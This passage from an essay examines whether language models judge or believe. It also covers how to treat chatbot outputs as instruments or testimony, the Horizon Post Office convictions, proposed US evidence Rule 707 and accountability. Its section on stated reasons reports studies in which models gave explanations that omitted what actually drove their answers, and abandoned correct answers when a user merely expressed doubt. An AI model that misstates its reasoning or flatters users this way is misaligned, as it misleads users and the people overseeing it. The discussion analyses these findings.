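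The experiment by Loru and colleagues supports much less than they claim. They conclude that delegating such ratings to a model replaces human judgment with statistical approximation, and members of the team write in Scientific American that models often match people "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning". But as Loru and colleagues point out, professional fact-checkers also look into who owns a site, so on that criterion the model was closer to the experts than the participants were. If using different criteria from the participants meant that the model wasn't judging, the fact-checkers wouldn't be judging either.

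The researchers object to how the model applies its criteria. They think a person who puts accuracy first is probably reasoning about the content, while a model that does the same is following associations between words. But the two rankings look the same, and the experiment didn't measure the process behind either. The results also give little sign that the participants reached their answers by reasoning carefully about the content.

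The models were also old by 2026. All six in the first test and the one in the second came out in 2024 or the first half of 2025, and none was a *reasoning model*, a model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. The error rates may therefore no longer hold. The claim about process doesn't depend on those rates, and the same group has given a general argument for it.

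### Epistemia and the seven differences

Loru and colleagues call the danger *epistemia*, an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible wording replaces checking. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes it as "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". A chatbot gives the user one fluent answer instead of documents to compare, as a search engine would.

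Epistemia, or having answers without having done the work of reaching them, is a condition of the user, so it is little evidence of whether the machine judges. A patient who believes whatever an excellent doctor tells her is in the same condition, although the doctor has certainly judged. To argue that the machine does not judge, Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare seven stages of human judgment with what they take to be the nearest counterparts in a language model.

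| Difference | In a person | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Senses and contact with other people | A written prompt |
| Parsing | Recognizing objects, people and intentions | Cutting text into tokens |
| Experience | Memories, intuitions and learned concepts | Patterns among the numbers that represent tokens |
| Motivation | Emotions and goals | Statistical inference in the network's layers |
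| Causal reasoning | Weighing and combining information | Combining whatever is in the text |
| Metacognition | Noticing errors and adjusting confidence | Forced confidence and invented facts |
| Value | Sensitivity to what matters | Predicting what is probable |

Some of these differences affect the likely quality of a judgment more than whether it counts as a judgment. A historian of the Thirty Years' War has only documents to work from, yet she still makes judgments. The differences in motivation and value are close to Brian Cantwell Smith's requirement that a judge must care, which is too strict for judgment in the ordinary sense.

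Causal reasoning and metacognition matter more, because a judge has to recognize what bears on a conclusion and when to abandon it. The table may understate the models' abilities here. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that large models could estimate fairly well how likely their own answers to multiple-choice questions were to be right.

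Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe text generation as a random walk from token to token. The procedure for picking tokens doesn't favor a true continuation over an equally probable false one, so invented facts and correct ones come from the same process. On this account, a "conclusion" is just where the walk stops. The random walk accurately describes how the program picks tokens, but it leaves out how the network calculates their probabilities. We could also describe a radiologist dictating a report as uttering one word after another with certain probabilities, but we couldn't learn from that description whether she was thinking.

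### From answering to believing

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call this kind of argument the "just an X" fallacy. It starts from a true claim, such as "ChatGPT predicts text", and concludes that ChatGPT *just* predicts text. But Michael Jordan is a basketball player and not just a basketball player, and a hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen but is also worth a hundred dollars.

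Cappelen and Dever reject the skeptical argument that predicting text explains everything a model does and so leaves nothing for beliefs to explain. They say nobody has produced such an explanation for a model or for a brain. They also argue that a skeptic who counts understanding questions as part of "everything" has granted that models understand, while one who leaves it out has assumed the conclusion.

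Their own case starts from the ordinary observation that ChatGPT answers when someone asks it for the capital of France. Things that answer questions normally understand them, and things that regularly answer correctly normally know the answers, which is why teachers set exams. They conclude that ChatGPT probably has beliefs and, by similar steps, that it probably has goals and intentions too.

Cappelen and Dever offer this as an argument from evidence, not a definition of belief. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we have good evidence that he is the murderer, even though an innocent explanation is possible. In their view, Searle's Chinese room likewise shows only that evidence of understanding could mislead us. A skeptic has to name something that the man in the room lacks, show that understanding requires it, and show that language models lack it too.

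Cappelen and Dever's argument relies heavily on the claim that people are excellent at telling things with minds from things without them. They note that we hardly ever think a tree is talking to us. But trees don't produce English sentences, so the relevant evidence is how well people judge machines that do. People did badly with an early one, ELIZA, which got users to confide in it by rearranging their own words. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing will show most of the signs by which we recognize a mind, whether or not it has one.

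They also suggest what they call a toy model of how a language model might come to believe something. In this model, ChatGPT believes a claim because its training has inclined it to say it. They compare this inclination to a native speaker's feeling that a sentence is grammatical, which comes from long exposure to the language and counts as evidence even when the speaker can't state the rule.

Frege's example of the actor raises a problem for this suggestion. If a user asks a model to play a man who thinks the earth is flat, the model becomes strongly inclined to say that the earth is flat. Either it now believes this, or being inclined to say something isn't enough for believing it. One could count only what the model says when it isn't playing a part, but developers also trained its ordinary helpful manner into it, so one would need a way to tell which inclinations are its own.

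In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein divide the question into whether a model has internal states that represent the world and whether it has stable dispositions to act on them. They think models do well on the first by the standards of several leading theories of representation, including ones like Dretske's. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) found evidence of such internal states in a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The network contained a record of which pieces were on which squares, and when the researchers altered that record, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

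Goldstein and Levinstein consider it an open question whether language models have the dispositions to act that belief requires. A person's belief that it is raining can lead her to take an umbrella, change her plans and warn a friend. Models showed something like this in some games, but the evidence was inconclusive. If a model tends to say one thing in one role and the opposite in another, we have little reason to think it believes either.

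### Explaining belief away

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine two ways of arguing that models have no minds. One is based on their failures. A student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but only guesses on everyone else's has probably memorized the tutor's questions, and models fail in similar ways. In an old riddle, a crash kills a boy's father, and the surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. Many models correctly answered that the surgeon is his mother, but they gave the same answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died in the crash.

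Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a well-known human error. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", though they know it was Noah's ark. They answer from habit in that case, but they can still reason. Some failures may not concern reasoning at all. Models have had trouble counting the letter *r* in "strawberry" because they receive the word as tokens such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake is more like misreading the word than miscounting its letters. Quattrociocchi and colleagues count splitting text into tokens among the seven ways in which models fall short of judging.

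The second kind of argument points to how models work or how developers trained them. It succeeds only if that explanation competes with the one in terms of beliefs and is better than it. Explaining a radiologist's speech by the firing of her neurons doesn't usually compete with explaining it by what she thinks. Similarly, "it predicts the next word" doesn't obviously compete with "it reasons", because correctly predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is a small arithmetic problem. An explanation in terms of abilities may also be better for predicting what a model will do next, since "it multiplies matrices" is equally true whatever the model does.

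This reply works well against Loru and colleagues' contrast between associations and reasoning, because an association between words can also be a reason. The link between "publishes corrections" and "reliable", for example, is a decent reason for trusting a newspaper.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the second kind of argument sometimes succeeds. The training text is full of people describing their feelings, which plausibly explains by itself why a model produces such descriptions. They therefore defend crediting models with beliefs and desires, which need not involve much, but urge more caution about consciousness. Their concession may apply more widely than they intend, because the training text is also full of people explaining how they reached their conclusions, so a model's account of its own reasoning could be an imitation too.

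### Whether the words mean anything

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that a string of words has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had the right kind of intentions, and that language models can't have such intentions. On their view, when a model produces "The patch is a tumor", the words have no literal meaning, so there is no statement for the model to believe.

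One objection to the first premise is that words get their meanings from a community of speakers. A man who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because he relies on other people to settle what "elm" refers to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that such reliance could replace a model's missing intentions. One could say in their support that the man intends to use the word as others do, which a model without intentions can't do.

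Pintarich's letter is a harder case. Celantano had not intended what it said about interest, yet all three appeal judges agreed on what it offered. Someone presumably wrote the template, so human intentions were indirectly involved. But people also wrote the text used to train language models, and it is unclear why such indirect intentions should count for the letter but not for a model.

Cappelen and Dever would reject the second premise by reversing the argument. ChatGPT plainly answers questions, they would say, so it must have whatever intentions answering requires. Each side assumes what the other denies, so neither can settle the second premise without an independent reason to think that models do or don't have intentions.

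Even if a language model's words were meaningless, it might still judge in some sense. Frege distinguished judging that something is so from saying it, and a dog that has never said anything may still take its dinner to be ready. But such a model could hardly give reasons for a conclusion, so it couldn't judge in the full sense. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that people can still learn truths from its outputs, as they do from tree rings.

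### Looking inside

Researchers can now examine a network's internal states directly. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to support or oppose each of 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." Each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers as it processes a statement. The researchers identified the direction in which these lists varied most across the statements. In layer 28 of 48, a statement's position along that direction had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's choice.

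The same direction almost perfectly matched (0.995) the one that separated true from false claims about alphabetical order, which don't involve values. Lu and colleagues call it the "Valence-Assent Axis" because it seems to carry both how good something is and whether the model agrees that it is so. They found a similar axis in all eight models they examined.

They then pushed the model's numbers along the axis while it worked. When they pushed it toward the false conclusion that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary, it wrote that *i* comes before *h*. On a question about toads and frogs, it wrote mainly about how the animals differ when they pushed it toward "no", and about how biologists classify them together when they pushed it toward "yes".

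This looks surprisingly like Frege's distinction, in that the thought stays the same while something else in the system moves between accepting and rejecting it. The push also did more than make the model say particular words, since it affected long essays but not a choice between "apple" and "banana".

But accepting a thought as true is different from liking it. A radiologist who concludes that a patch is a tumor thinks the conclusion is true but terrible. If a model represents truth and liking on nearly the same axis, then what Lu and colleagues found may be closer to a general "yes" than to accepting something as true. However, they say this axis isn't identical to the more specialized ones, so a model may be able to tell the two apart.

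Lu and colleagues conclude that the model reasons to support its verdict. But the push might have distorted the reasons and the answer separately, so the experiment doesn't show that an undisturbed model decides first and argues afterwards. In essays on controversial statements, 67 percent of the arguments were still sound under the strongest push toward opposition, and 37 percent under the strongest push toward support.

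In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers set out a more ambitious aim, which is to keep a running log of a system's propositional attitudes. A *propositional attitude* is a stance toward a claim, such as believing, doubting or hoping that the patch is harmless. Present methods are better at finding concepts than attitudes. They might show that the concept "tumor" is active in a network, but it could be active whether the network was asserting that there is a tumor, ruling one out or telling a story about one.

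Cappelen and Dever doubt that such methods can discover thoughts at all. If researchers find the image that most excites some part of a network and decide that it shows a dog's snout, the label "snout" comes from the researchers, while the image is a pattern of pixels. This warning about labels is fair, but it applies less to experiments that alter a state and predict what changes, as with the Othello network, because the predictions test whether the label is right.

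### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

If a judge must be able to give reasons, it matters whether a model's stated reasons influenced its answer, and often they did not. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their arguments for that choice almost never mentioned the pattern.

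Reasoning models have done somewhat better. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Another Anthropic team traced how a smaller Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

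People also give inaccurate accounts of what caused their answers. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings and favored the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position, and when the researchers suggested that position had mattered, nearly all denied it. So an inaccurate explanation doesn't by itself show that an answer wasn't a judgment.

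Still, a conclusion should depend on the reason given for it. If the radiologist says she suspects a tumor because of the patch's edge, she should become less sure when she learns that the edge was a fold of skin. Researchers can test language models in the same way, by changing the fact a model cites and checking whether its conclusion changes. The models can at least take in new information, which the mammography software could not. If told that a surgeon operated on that spot last month, a model will usually revise its answer and give a reason.

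But a language model may also revise its answer for no reason. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that chatbots often gave up correct answers when a user merely expressed doubt. In Brandom's terms, such a model makes a claim but does not stand by it. A doctor who withdrew every diagnosis when a colleague expressed doubt would not be much use at a consensus conference, even if her first opinions were good.

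### Reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models weaken the claim that nothing in how language models are made favors truth. Developers train them partly on problems with checkable answers, such as proofs and programs, and reinforce whatever steps led to a correct result. This training gives the models a standard for error other than failing to resemble human text. At least in subjects where someone can check the answer, they have the kind of history Dretske asked for. The training doesn't ensure that the written steps show how the model reached its answer, because it can reward a correct answer reached in some other way.

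In Loru and colleagues' experiment, programmers had fixed the order of the steps, and no agent could go back for a third article. By 2026, people were using agents that could decide what to look up, run a test, notice that it had failed and try something else. Such an agent can get evidence from outside its prompt. It also acts on its conclusions over many steps, and Goldstein and Levinstein had found the earlier evidence for that kind of action inconclusive. If an agent writes in its notes that a file is corrupt and then avoids that file for the rest of the job, saying that it believes the file is corrupt explains its behavior better than any description of how it predicts the next token.

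The mix-up with the missing scar would be a good test of such an agent, which could notice that the images didn't match the woman's record and stop to ask why. If its instructions mentioned mix-ups, the agent might do this by following a rule. If they didn't, it would be giving up its view of the case because the facts didn't fit, which Smith thought no machine could yet do. A clinic could test this by attaching the wrong images to some test records, with no warning in the instructions, and counting how often the agent and the radiologists each stop.

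## Reading an output as an instrument or as a witness

A clinic that counts how often an AI agent stops when there is a mix-up is testing the agent roughly as a technician tests a thermometer. The clinic could also ask the agent why it stopped, as it would ask a colleague. People rely on thermometers and colleagues for different reasons, and it is unclear which reasons apply to a machine that answers in sentences.

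Suppose a woman who takes simvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, asks a chatbot whether she can also take the antibiotic azithromycin, and it replies that the combination is safe. She could treat the reply like a gauge reading or like a pharmacist's answer, and she would need to check different things in each case.

### Gauges and pharmacists

Philosophers call a belief *instrument-based* if it comes from reading an instrument and *testimony-based* if it comes from taking a speaker's word. *Testimony* here means telling someone that something is so, which invites them to believe it because the speaker said it.

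People can rely on a thermometer because someone has calibrated it against known values and because a known mechanism ties its readings to temperature. Mercury expands when it gets warmer, regardless of who is looking. Polanyi's blind man relies on his stick in a similar way, without treating it as a witness.

A pharmacist has to know about drugs, say what she believes, and answer for what she says. If she tells a customer that two drugs are safe to take together without looking it up, the customer has a complaint against her even if no harm follows. A thermometer has none of these duties, so its user can't have that kind of complaint against it.

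The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues that the difference between relying on an instrument and relying on a witness affects what justifies the resulting belief. A speaker is subject to standards that don't apply to a gauge, because she can be careless or dishonest. He adds that people who read instruments also depend on other people. A man who uses a pharmacy's blood pressure monitor hasn't calibrated it, but common practices entitle him to expect that somebody has. He is relying on other people's upkeep of the machine, while a customer who asks the pharmacist a question is relying on her word.

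Ori Freiman, another philosopher, thinks that chatbots fit neither category. Theories of instruments are about whether a gauge is reliable and whether its user can read it. They were made for signals like the green light on a charger, and they offer little help with an output that is already a sentence and may be false or sexist. Theories of testimony usually require a speaker who intends to tell people things and whom people can trust and blame. Freiman denies that chatbots meet these conditions. Whether models believe what they output is disputed, but the blame condition would be a problem even if they did.

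Freiman argues against treating a chatbot's output as testimony from the many people who wrote its training text, because those people did not intend to tell anyone what the output states. He proposes a third category, *technology-based belief*, for beliefs based on ordinary-language output from a non-human source.

The label is accurate, but it doesn't help the woman decide whether to take the pills. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, similarly objects that Freiman gives only a rough sketch and doesn't explain when a technology-based belief is justified.

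### Taking an output at face value

Iizuka proposes classifying these beliefs by how the hearer takes the output. If the woman believes just what the chatbot tells her, she regards it as a testifier. If she uses its output to work out something else, she regards it as an instrument.

He gives the example of a clock he keeps ten minutes fast so he won't be late. When it shows 1:55, he concludes that it is about 1:45. The clock is always wrong, but it is *stable*, and he knows how far off it is. He could learn nothing from a clock that was sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast.

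People can also treat one another as instruments. According to a famous story, the investor Joseph Kennedy heard a shoeshine boy recommend buying stocks shortly before the crash of 1929 and decided to sell, treating the boy's advice as a sign of the state of the market. Iizuka notes that doing this to people is a little disrespectful, but users needn't worry about insulting a chatbot. They can also ask it the same question in twenty slightly different ways and share the quirks they find with millions of others. Iizuka found that ChatGPT often translated "defeat", which in the theory of knowledge means undermining the grounds for a belief, with the Japanese word for losing. Once he knew this, he could correct it.

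This gives the augmentation view a more exact meaning than usual. Treating an output as information means reasoning from the fact that the machine produced it, and the conclusion may be quite different from the output itself. But Iizuka could correct the translation because he already knew the technical term in both languages. The woman has no such knowledge about drugs, and she doesn't know whether this chatbot outputs "safe" too often. A quirk that other users have documented may also disappear when the company updates the model.

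She will probably take the answer at face value, then, or ignore it. Iizuka has a simple model of this case as well. Let *a* be the chance that the chatbot's statement is true, and *b* the chance that the hearer sorts it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. She believes a true statement with probability *ab* and a false one with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The chance that a statement she believes is true is therefore

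*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

A good listener can apparently get reliable beliefs from a poor source. If the chatbot is right 60 percent of the time and the listener correctly sorts true answers from false ones 90 percent of the time, then about 93 percent of the answers the listener accepts are true (0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04)).

But nearly all of that reliability comes from the listener. Without a chatbot, someone who sorts claims this well would still be right nine times in ten about claims that were equally likely to be true or false. For a woman who can't tell true statements about drugs from false ones, *b* is 50 percent, and the formula's result is 60 percent, the same as the chatbot's own reliability. The model is therefore encouraging for pharmacists but not for most of their customers. It also assumes that false statements are as easy to sort as true ones. Iizuka admits that nobody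 knows whether people can detect a chatbot's falsehoods as they detect one another's.

### Opaque methods in science

Scientists have a similar problem with *deep learning*, the training of networks with many layers, because nobody can follow how such a network gets from its input to its output. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on these networks, but argues that this is a new kind of justification.

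He first compares neural networks to instruments that work by a physical process. A Geiger counter detects radiation because a charged particle passing through a gas knocks an electron loose, which knocks more loose, until there is a measurable current. The user doesn't need to understand this, only to have good reason to believe that some steady physical process connects the instrument to what it measures. Galileo, for example, kept improving his telescopes before anyone had an adequate theory of refraction. A network runs on a physical computer, but a mathematical function that it learned from examples determines its output, and no law of nature connects that function to proteins or pills.

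Other instruments, such as a computer simulation of the weather, work by carrying out a procedure. Nobody can check every step, but scientists know the equations and why the method for solving them works. For a trained network, they know the arithmetic but not what principle, if any, it follows, so they can't say where that principle will stop applying.

Duede thinks the comparison with experts fails for a related reason. A physicist may accept a theorem because a respected mathematician says it is true. That is reasonable only because somebody has the proof and others can examine it. Even if a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them in this way.

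Duede thinks a good score on new examples is not enough to show that a network is reliable, because developers can train many networks that do equally well on a test and then behave very differently in use. Cases that were rare in the test may also be fairly common in the world. He makes an exception for outputs that scientists can verify independently, since it then doesn't matter how the network found them.

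Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, is more worried about the people involved. Modern researchers depend on colleagues whose work they can't check, and many philosophers hold that this calls for trust and not just reliance. Someone who trusts can be betrayed, not just disappointed. On the usual view, as she reconstructs it, a scientist may use an instrument she doesn't understand if somebody else understands it, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust. Nobody fully understands how an opaque network reaches its results, so a scientist who uses one is relying on it blindly, and the network can't take responsibility for itself.

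AlphaFold2, a network from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, is probably the best argument against both of them. In 2020 it entered a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, on a scale where 90 is roughly as good as an experiment. It also estimates how far to trust each part of a prediction. Biologists around the world now use its predictions, though nobody can state the principle by which it predicts a protein's shape. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018, about computer simulations, that a method's record of reliable results can justify believing it even if its workings are opaque.

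This seems right for proteins like those in the contest, because the test was blind, the predictions were judged against physical evidence, and the organizers had no stake in the result. Such a test also partly answers Koskinen, because a person can take responsibility for it without understanding the network. That person could say what the test covered, how often the network failed, and where it hasn't been tried.

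Duede's worry applies once someone goes beyond what the test covered. A structural biologist might ask how a mutation changes a protein's shape or what happens when a drug binds to it, but a high score on ordinary proteins doesn't show how well AlphaFold2 will predict either. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with experimental data and found errors even in some parts that AlphaFold2 had marked as very reliable. They recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses. Biologists can often do that because they can run the experiment, which the woman with the antibiotic can't sensibly do.

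### Checking a claim that two drugs are safe together

She, or more likely a hospital that wants to offer such a chatbot, could look for two kinds of evidence. One is the kind that supports a gauge. Imagine that pharmacists put 1,000 pairs of drugs to the chatbot, of which a standard reference lists 900 as harmless together and 100 as risky. It calls 880 of the harmless pairs safe, and also 20 of the risky ones. (The numbers are invented.)

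Of the chatbot's 900 "safe" answers, 20 are wrong, or about 2 percent. Those 20 are a fifth of the dangerous pairs, and the 2 percent holds only where dangerous pairs are as rare as they were in the test. Suppose half the pairs that doctors ask about on a hospital ward are dangerous, because doctors there mostly ask about combinations that already worry them. If the chatbot makes errors at the same rates, then out of 1,000 questions it will call about 489 harmless pairs and 100 dangerous ones safe, so 17 percent of its "safe" answers will be wrong.

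The hospital should therefore ask where the test questions came from before it asks about the score. It should also ask whether the chatbot is right more often when it expresses more confidence, since that relationship made AlphaFold2's estimates useful. The woman could not learn from any of these figures why her two drugs are safe together.

For that, she could ask the chatbot for its reasons, as she would ask a pharmacist. A good answer would be that azithromycin hardly affects the enzyme that breaks down simvastatin. A pharmacist can look that up. The pharmacist can also test whether the reason matters to the chatbot's answer by asking about clarithromycin, a related antibiotic that strongly blocks the enzyme and that doctors should not prescribe with simvastatin. The answer should change. If the chatbot calls that combination safe too, for the same reason, then its reason for azithromycin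 was worth very little. The pharmacist could also express doubt without offering any new fact, and see whether the chatbot changes its answer.

These questions show whether a claim fits with other claims, which a tally of right and wrong answers does not. Arguments of this sort can still turn out to be false, as with the many plausible mechanisms in pharmacology that made no difference to patients, and the questions don't measure how often that happens.

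Some dangers would get past both checks. If two drugs interact in a way that nobody has discovered, the reference will list them as harmless, the chatbot will score a point for agreeing, and its reasons will sound fine. The woman may also have a heart condition that she didn't think to mention. Azithromycin can disturb the heart's rhythm, so a correct answer about simvastatin could still be bad advice for her. A pharmacist should ask about heart conditions, and some chatbots will too. The hospital could test how often they ask, but the woman couldn't tell from a good average whether the chatbot had asked everything that mattered in her case.

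Checking a chatbot as both an instrument and a witness takes more work than checking a thermometer or asking a pharmacist. That is a reason to be suspicious when someone treats an output as only one of these and skips the checks for the other, as the English courts did for years.

### The Horizon convictions

Around 2000, the British Post Office installed Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches and had to repay any losses that were their fault. Horizon often showed shortfalls in branch accounts. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that involved its figures, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions.

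Until 2000, a party that relied on a computer record in an English criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought this rule was burdensome and of little use, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a mechanical instrument was in working order unless there was evidence that it wasn't. They had used it for devices such as traffic lights, where it makes sense because a traffic light is simple and many drivers will notice if it goes wrong.

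Horizon was a large program that its owners kept changing, and a subpostmaster whose figures didn't add up could see only the total. The presumption allowed her to offer evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that might have contained it. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked for more of these records before her trial in 2010 and did not get them. The jury convicted her of stealing about £75,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

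In 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs in Horizon could make money seem to be missing and had done so many times. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction along with 38 others in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more.

Horizon's output was treated only as information, as the augmentation view recommends, and people made every decision to prosecute and convict. Calling it information made things worse, because the courts presumed that information from instruments was correct. If a bookkeeper had sworn that £75,000 was missing, the defense could have asked how she knew.

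Defenders of the augmentation view can fairly say that they advise weighing an output as evidence, which the courts failed to do. But people who hear that something is "just a reading" tend to think of a thermometer and don't ask for the calibration record, so the advice needs to include asking for it.

Having a human expert testify about the output would not have been enough either. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence at Misra's trial, and a barrister later warned the Post Office that the engineer had failed to disclose bugs he knew about.

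In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice began consulting on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases that computers work correctly. It suggested excluding routine material, such as text messages and breathalyser readings, from any reform. The presumption still applied when the consultation closed that April. To replace it, Parliament will have to define how a breathalyser differs from the Post Office's Horizon system, since both are computers that print numbers.

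### Proposed Rule 707

American rule-makers have run into the same difficulty in trying to hold some machine output to the standard for expert witnesses. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls an expert must show that her testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule also covers an expert who uses AI to reach her opinion. But Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee on evidence rules, explains that it doesn't clearly apply if no expert testifies. A party could present a face-recognition match through somebody who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works (Furman 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

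The committee responded with a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. "Machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the requirements of Rule 702 if the same statement from a person would be expert testimony. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the committee's example of a malpractice case in which an AI report concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis. The rule would not have applied to simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales.

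One objection is that a machine's outputs aren't testimony, so a standard for witnesses shouldn't apply to them. American courts do generally treat them differently from testimony. In 2015, a federal appeals court held that a marker Google Earth had placed on a map was not hearsay (a statement someone made outside court), because a program had made it, not a person. Furman's committee agrees that the hearsay rule probably can't help, since its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker.

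But the objection doesn't defeat the proposal. Rule 702 mainly tests whether a method is reliable, and that test makes sense whether or not a person vouches for the result. A court could apply it to a face-recognition match without treating the program as a sworn witness.

The committee received more than 70 written comments, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*, and heard witnesses in January 2026. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that the rule would cover location data and surveillance footage that courts now admit routinely. Others expected it to favor parties who could afford technical experts. A few thought there was no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that courts were already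 admitting machine-generated evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now. It rewrote the draft but chose to hear from technical specialists before publishing the new version. The rewritten rule applies only to "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. It normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but allows other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party offering the evidence must also give the other side reasonable notice.

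The explanatory note to the new draft combines both positions in the argument over AlphaFold2. Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a court should usually find that its method has not been shown to be reliable, which is close to Duede's position. A party can overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by producing studies that show a low error rate. Courts should then ask whether those studies resemble the case at hand, and whether anyone independent of the developer has been able to test the system. A hospital could usefully ask the same things about a chatbot that answers questions on drugs.

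The note's answer on cross-examination is less certain. The other side could point out inconsistencies in the system's earlier outputs, as lawyers do with people's earlier statements. The judge could also warn the jury that machines make mistakes, though printed reminders did little to help Skitka's students.

The specialists met the committee in Boston on 15 October. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), a law firm's account, says they struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, and mentions no vote on the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are moving slowly toward shelving the judiciary's AI rules altogether.

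The trouble over definitions has practical consequences. Horizon kept accounts, which most people would call an ordinary use of software. A court could easily conclude that it made no predictions, recommendations or decisions, in which case the May draft would not have applied to it.

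## Who answers for the outcome

A rule of evidence can keep an unreliable output from a jury, but it doesn't decide who must remedy the harm an output causes. On the augmentation view, the answer seems easy. If the software only supplies information and the radiologist makes the judgment, then the radiologist is responsible for the harm to the woman she wrongly sent home.

If the machine judged nothing, it can't be blamed, but that doesn't show that anyone else is to blame. When a bridge collapses under a truck, nobody blames the bridge, and nobody concludes from this that the driver is at fault. Blaming the radiologist likewise requires evidence about her, not only about the machine.

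*Accountability* means having to explain an outcome, put it right and bear the consequences. It is also broader than blame. A hospital can owe a patient an explanation and a second operation even if everyone on its staff worked carefully.

### What a user can know and control

People usually blame someone for a harm only if she had some control over it, knew or should have known that it might happen, and had a fair chance to act otherwise. A user of AI can fail to meet any one of these conditions.

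The philosopher Dina Babushkina gives an example of a user who lacks knowledge. Someone has to decide whether to adopt an animal she cannot see, and wants it only if it is a dog. An AI system with a "high success rate" gives her the probability, as a percentage, that it is a dog. But every wolf in the system's training photos stood in snow, so it learned to identify wolves by the snow. It may classify a wolf on grass as a dog, and she doesn't know about this flaw.

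Babushkina does not think AI generally excuses its users. She writes that it isn't a gun to the head or a hurricane, and that a user who can still look for more information may be to blame for letting her own grasp of the evidence weaken. This seems right about a radiologist who has the scan in front of her and stops looking at it. It is harder to apply to the person with the animal, who has nothing else to look at, though she might still deserve blame for bringing it home based only on a percentage.

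Sometimes a user's ignorance is somebody else's fault. Lord Sales, a judge on the UK Supreme Court, fears that people will lose the ability to tell when a machine is wrong. Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026) reports that he thinks junior lawyers learn which cases matter by reading 50 of them, and that some may need training without AI. If a firm skips that training to save money and its lawyers then miss the machine's errors, the firm deserves much of the blame.

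A judge's control over machine-made decisions can be nominal if she has the power to reject any of them but not the time to examine them all. In a speech reported in Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026), Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls (the head of civil justice in England and Wales), predicted that a judge who receives 1,000 such decisions will end up approving them because of economic and time pressures. If she has one eight-hour day for them, she can spend less than 29 seconds on each.

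A user may also know that an output is wrong and be able to override it, but face serious consequences for doing so. Suppose a clinic fires radiologists who disagree with the software too often. That rule would not excuse a radiologist who sent home a patient she believed had a tumor, but it would make the radiologist less blameworthy and the manager who wrote it more blameworthy.

Automation bias makes some of these lapses predictable. If most people in the same position would have followed the wrong instruction, it makes sense to examine the role of whoever put the person there.

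### Where the blame goes

In "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four ways computers make it harder to hold anyone accountable.

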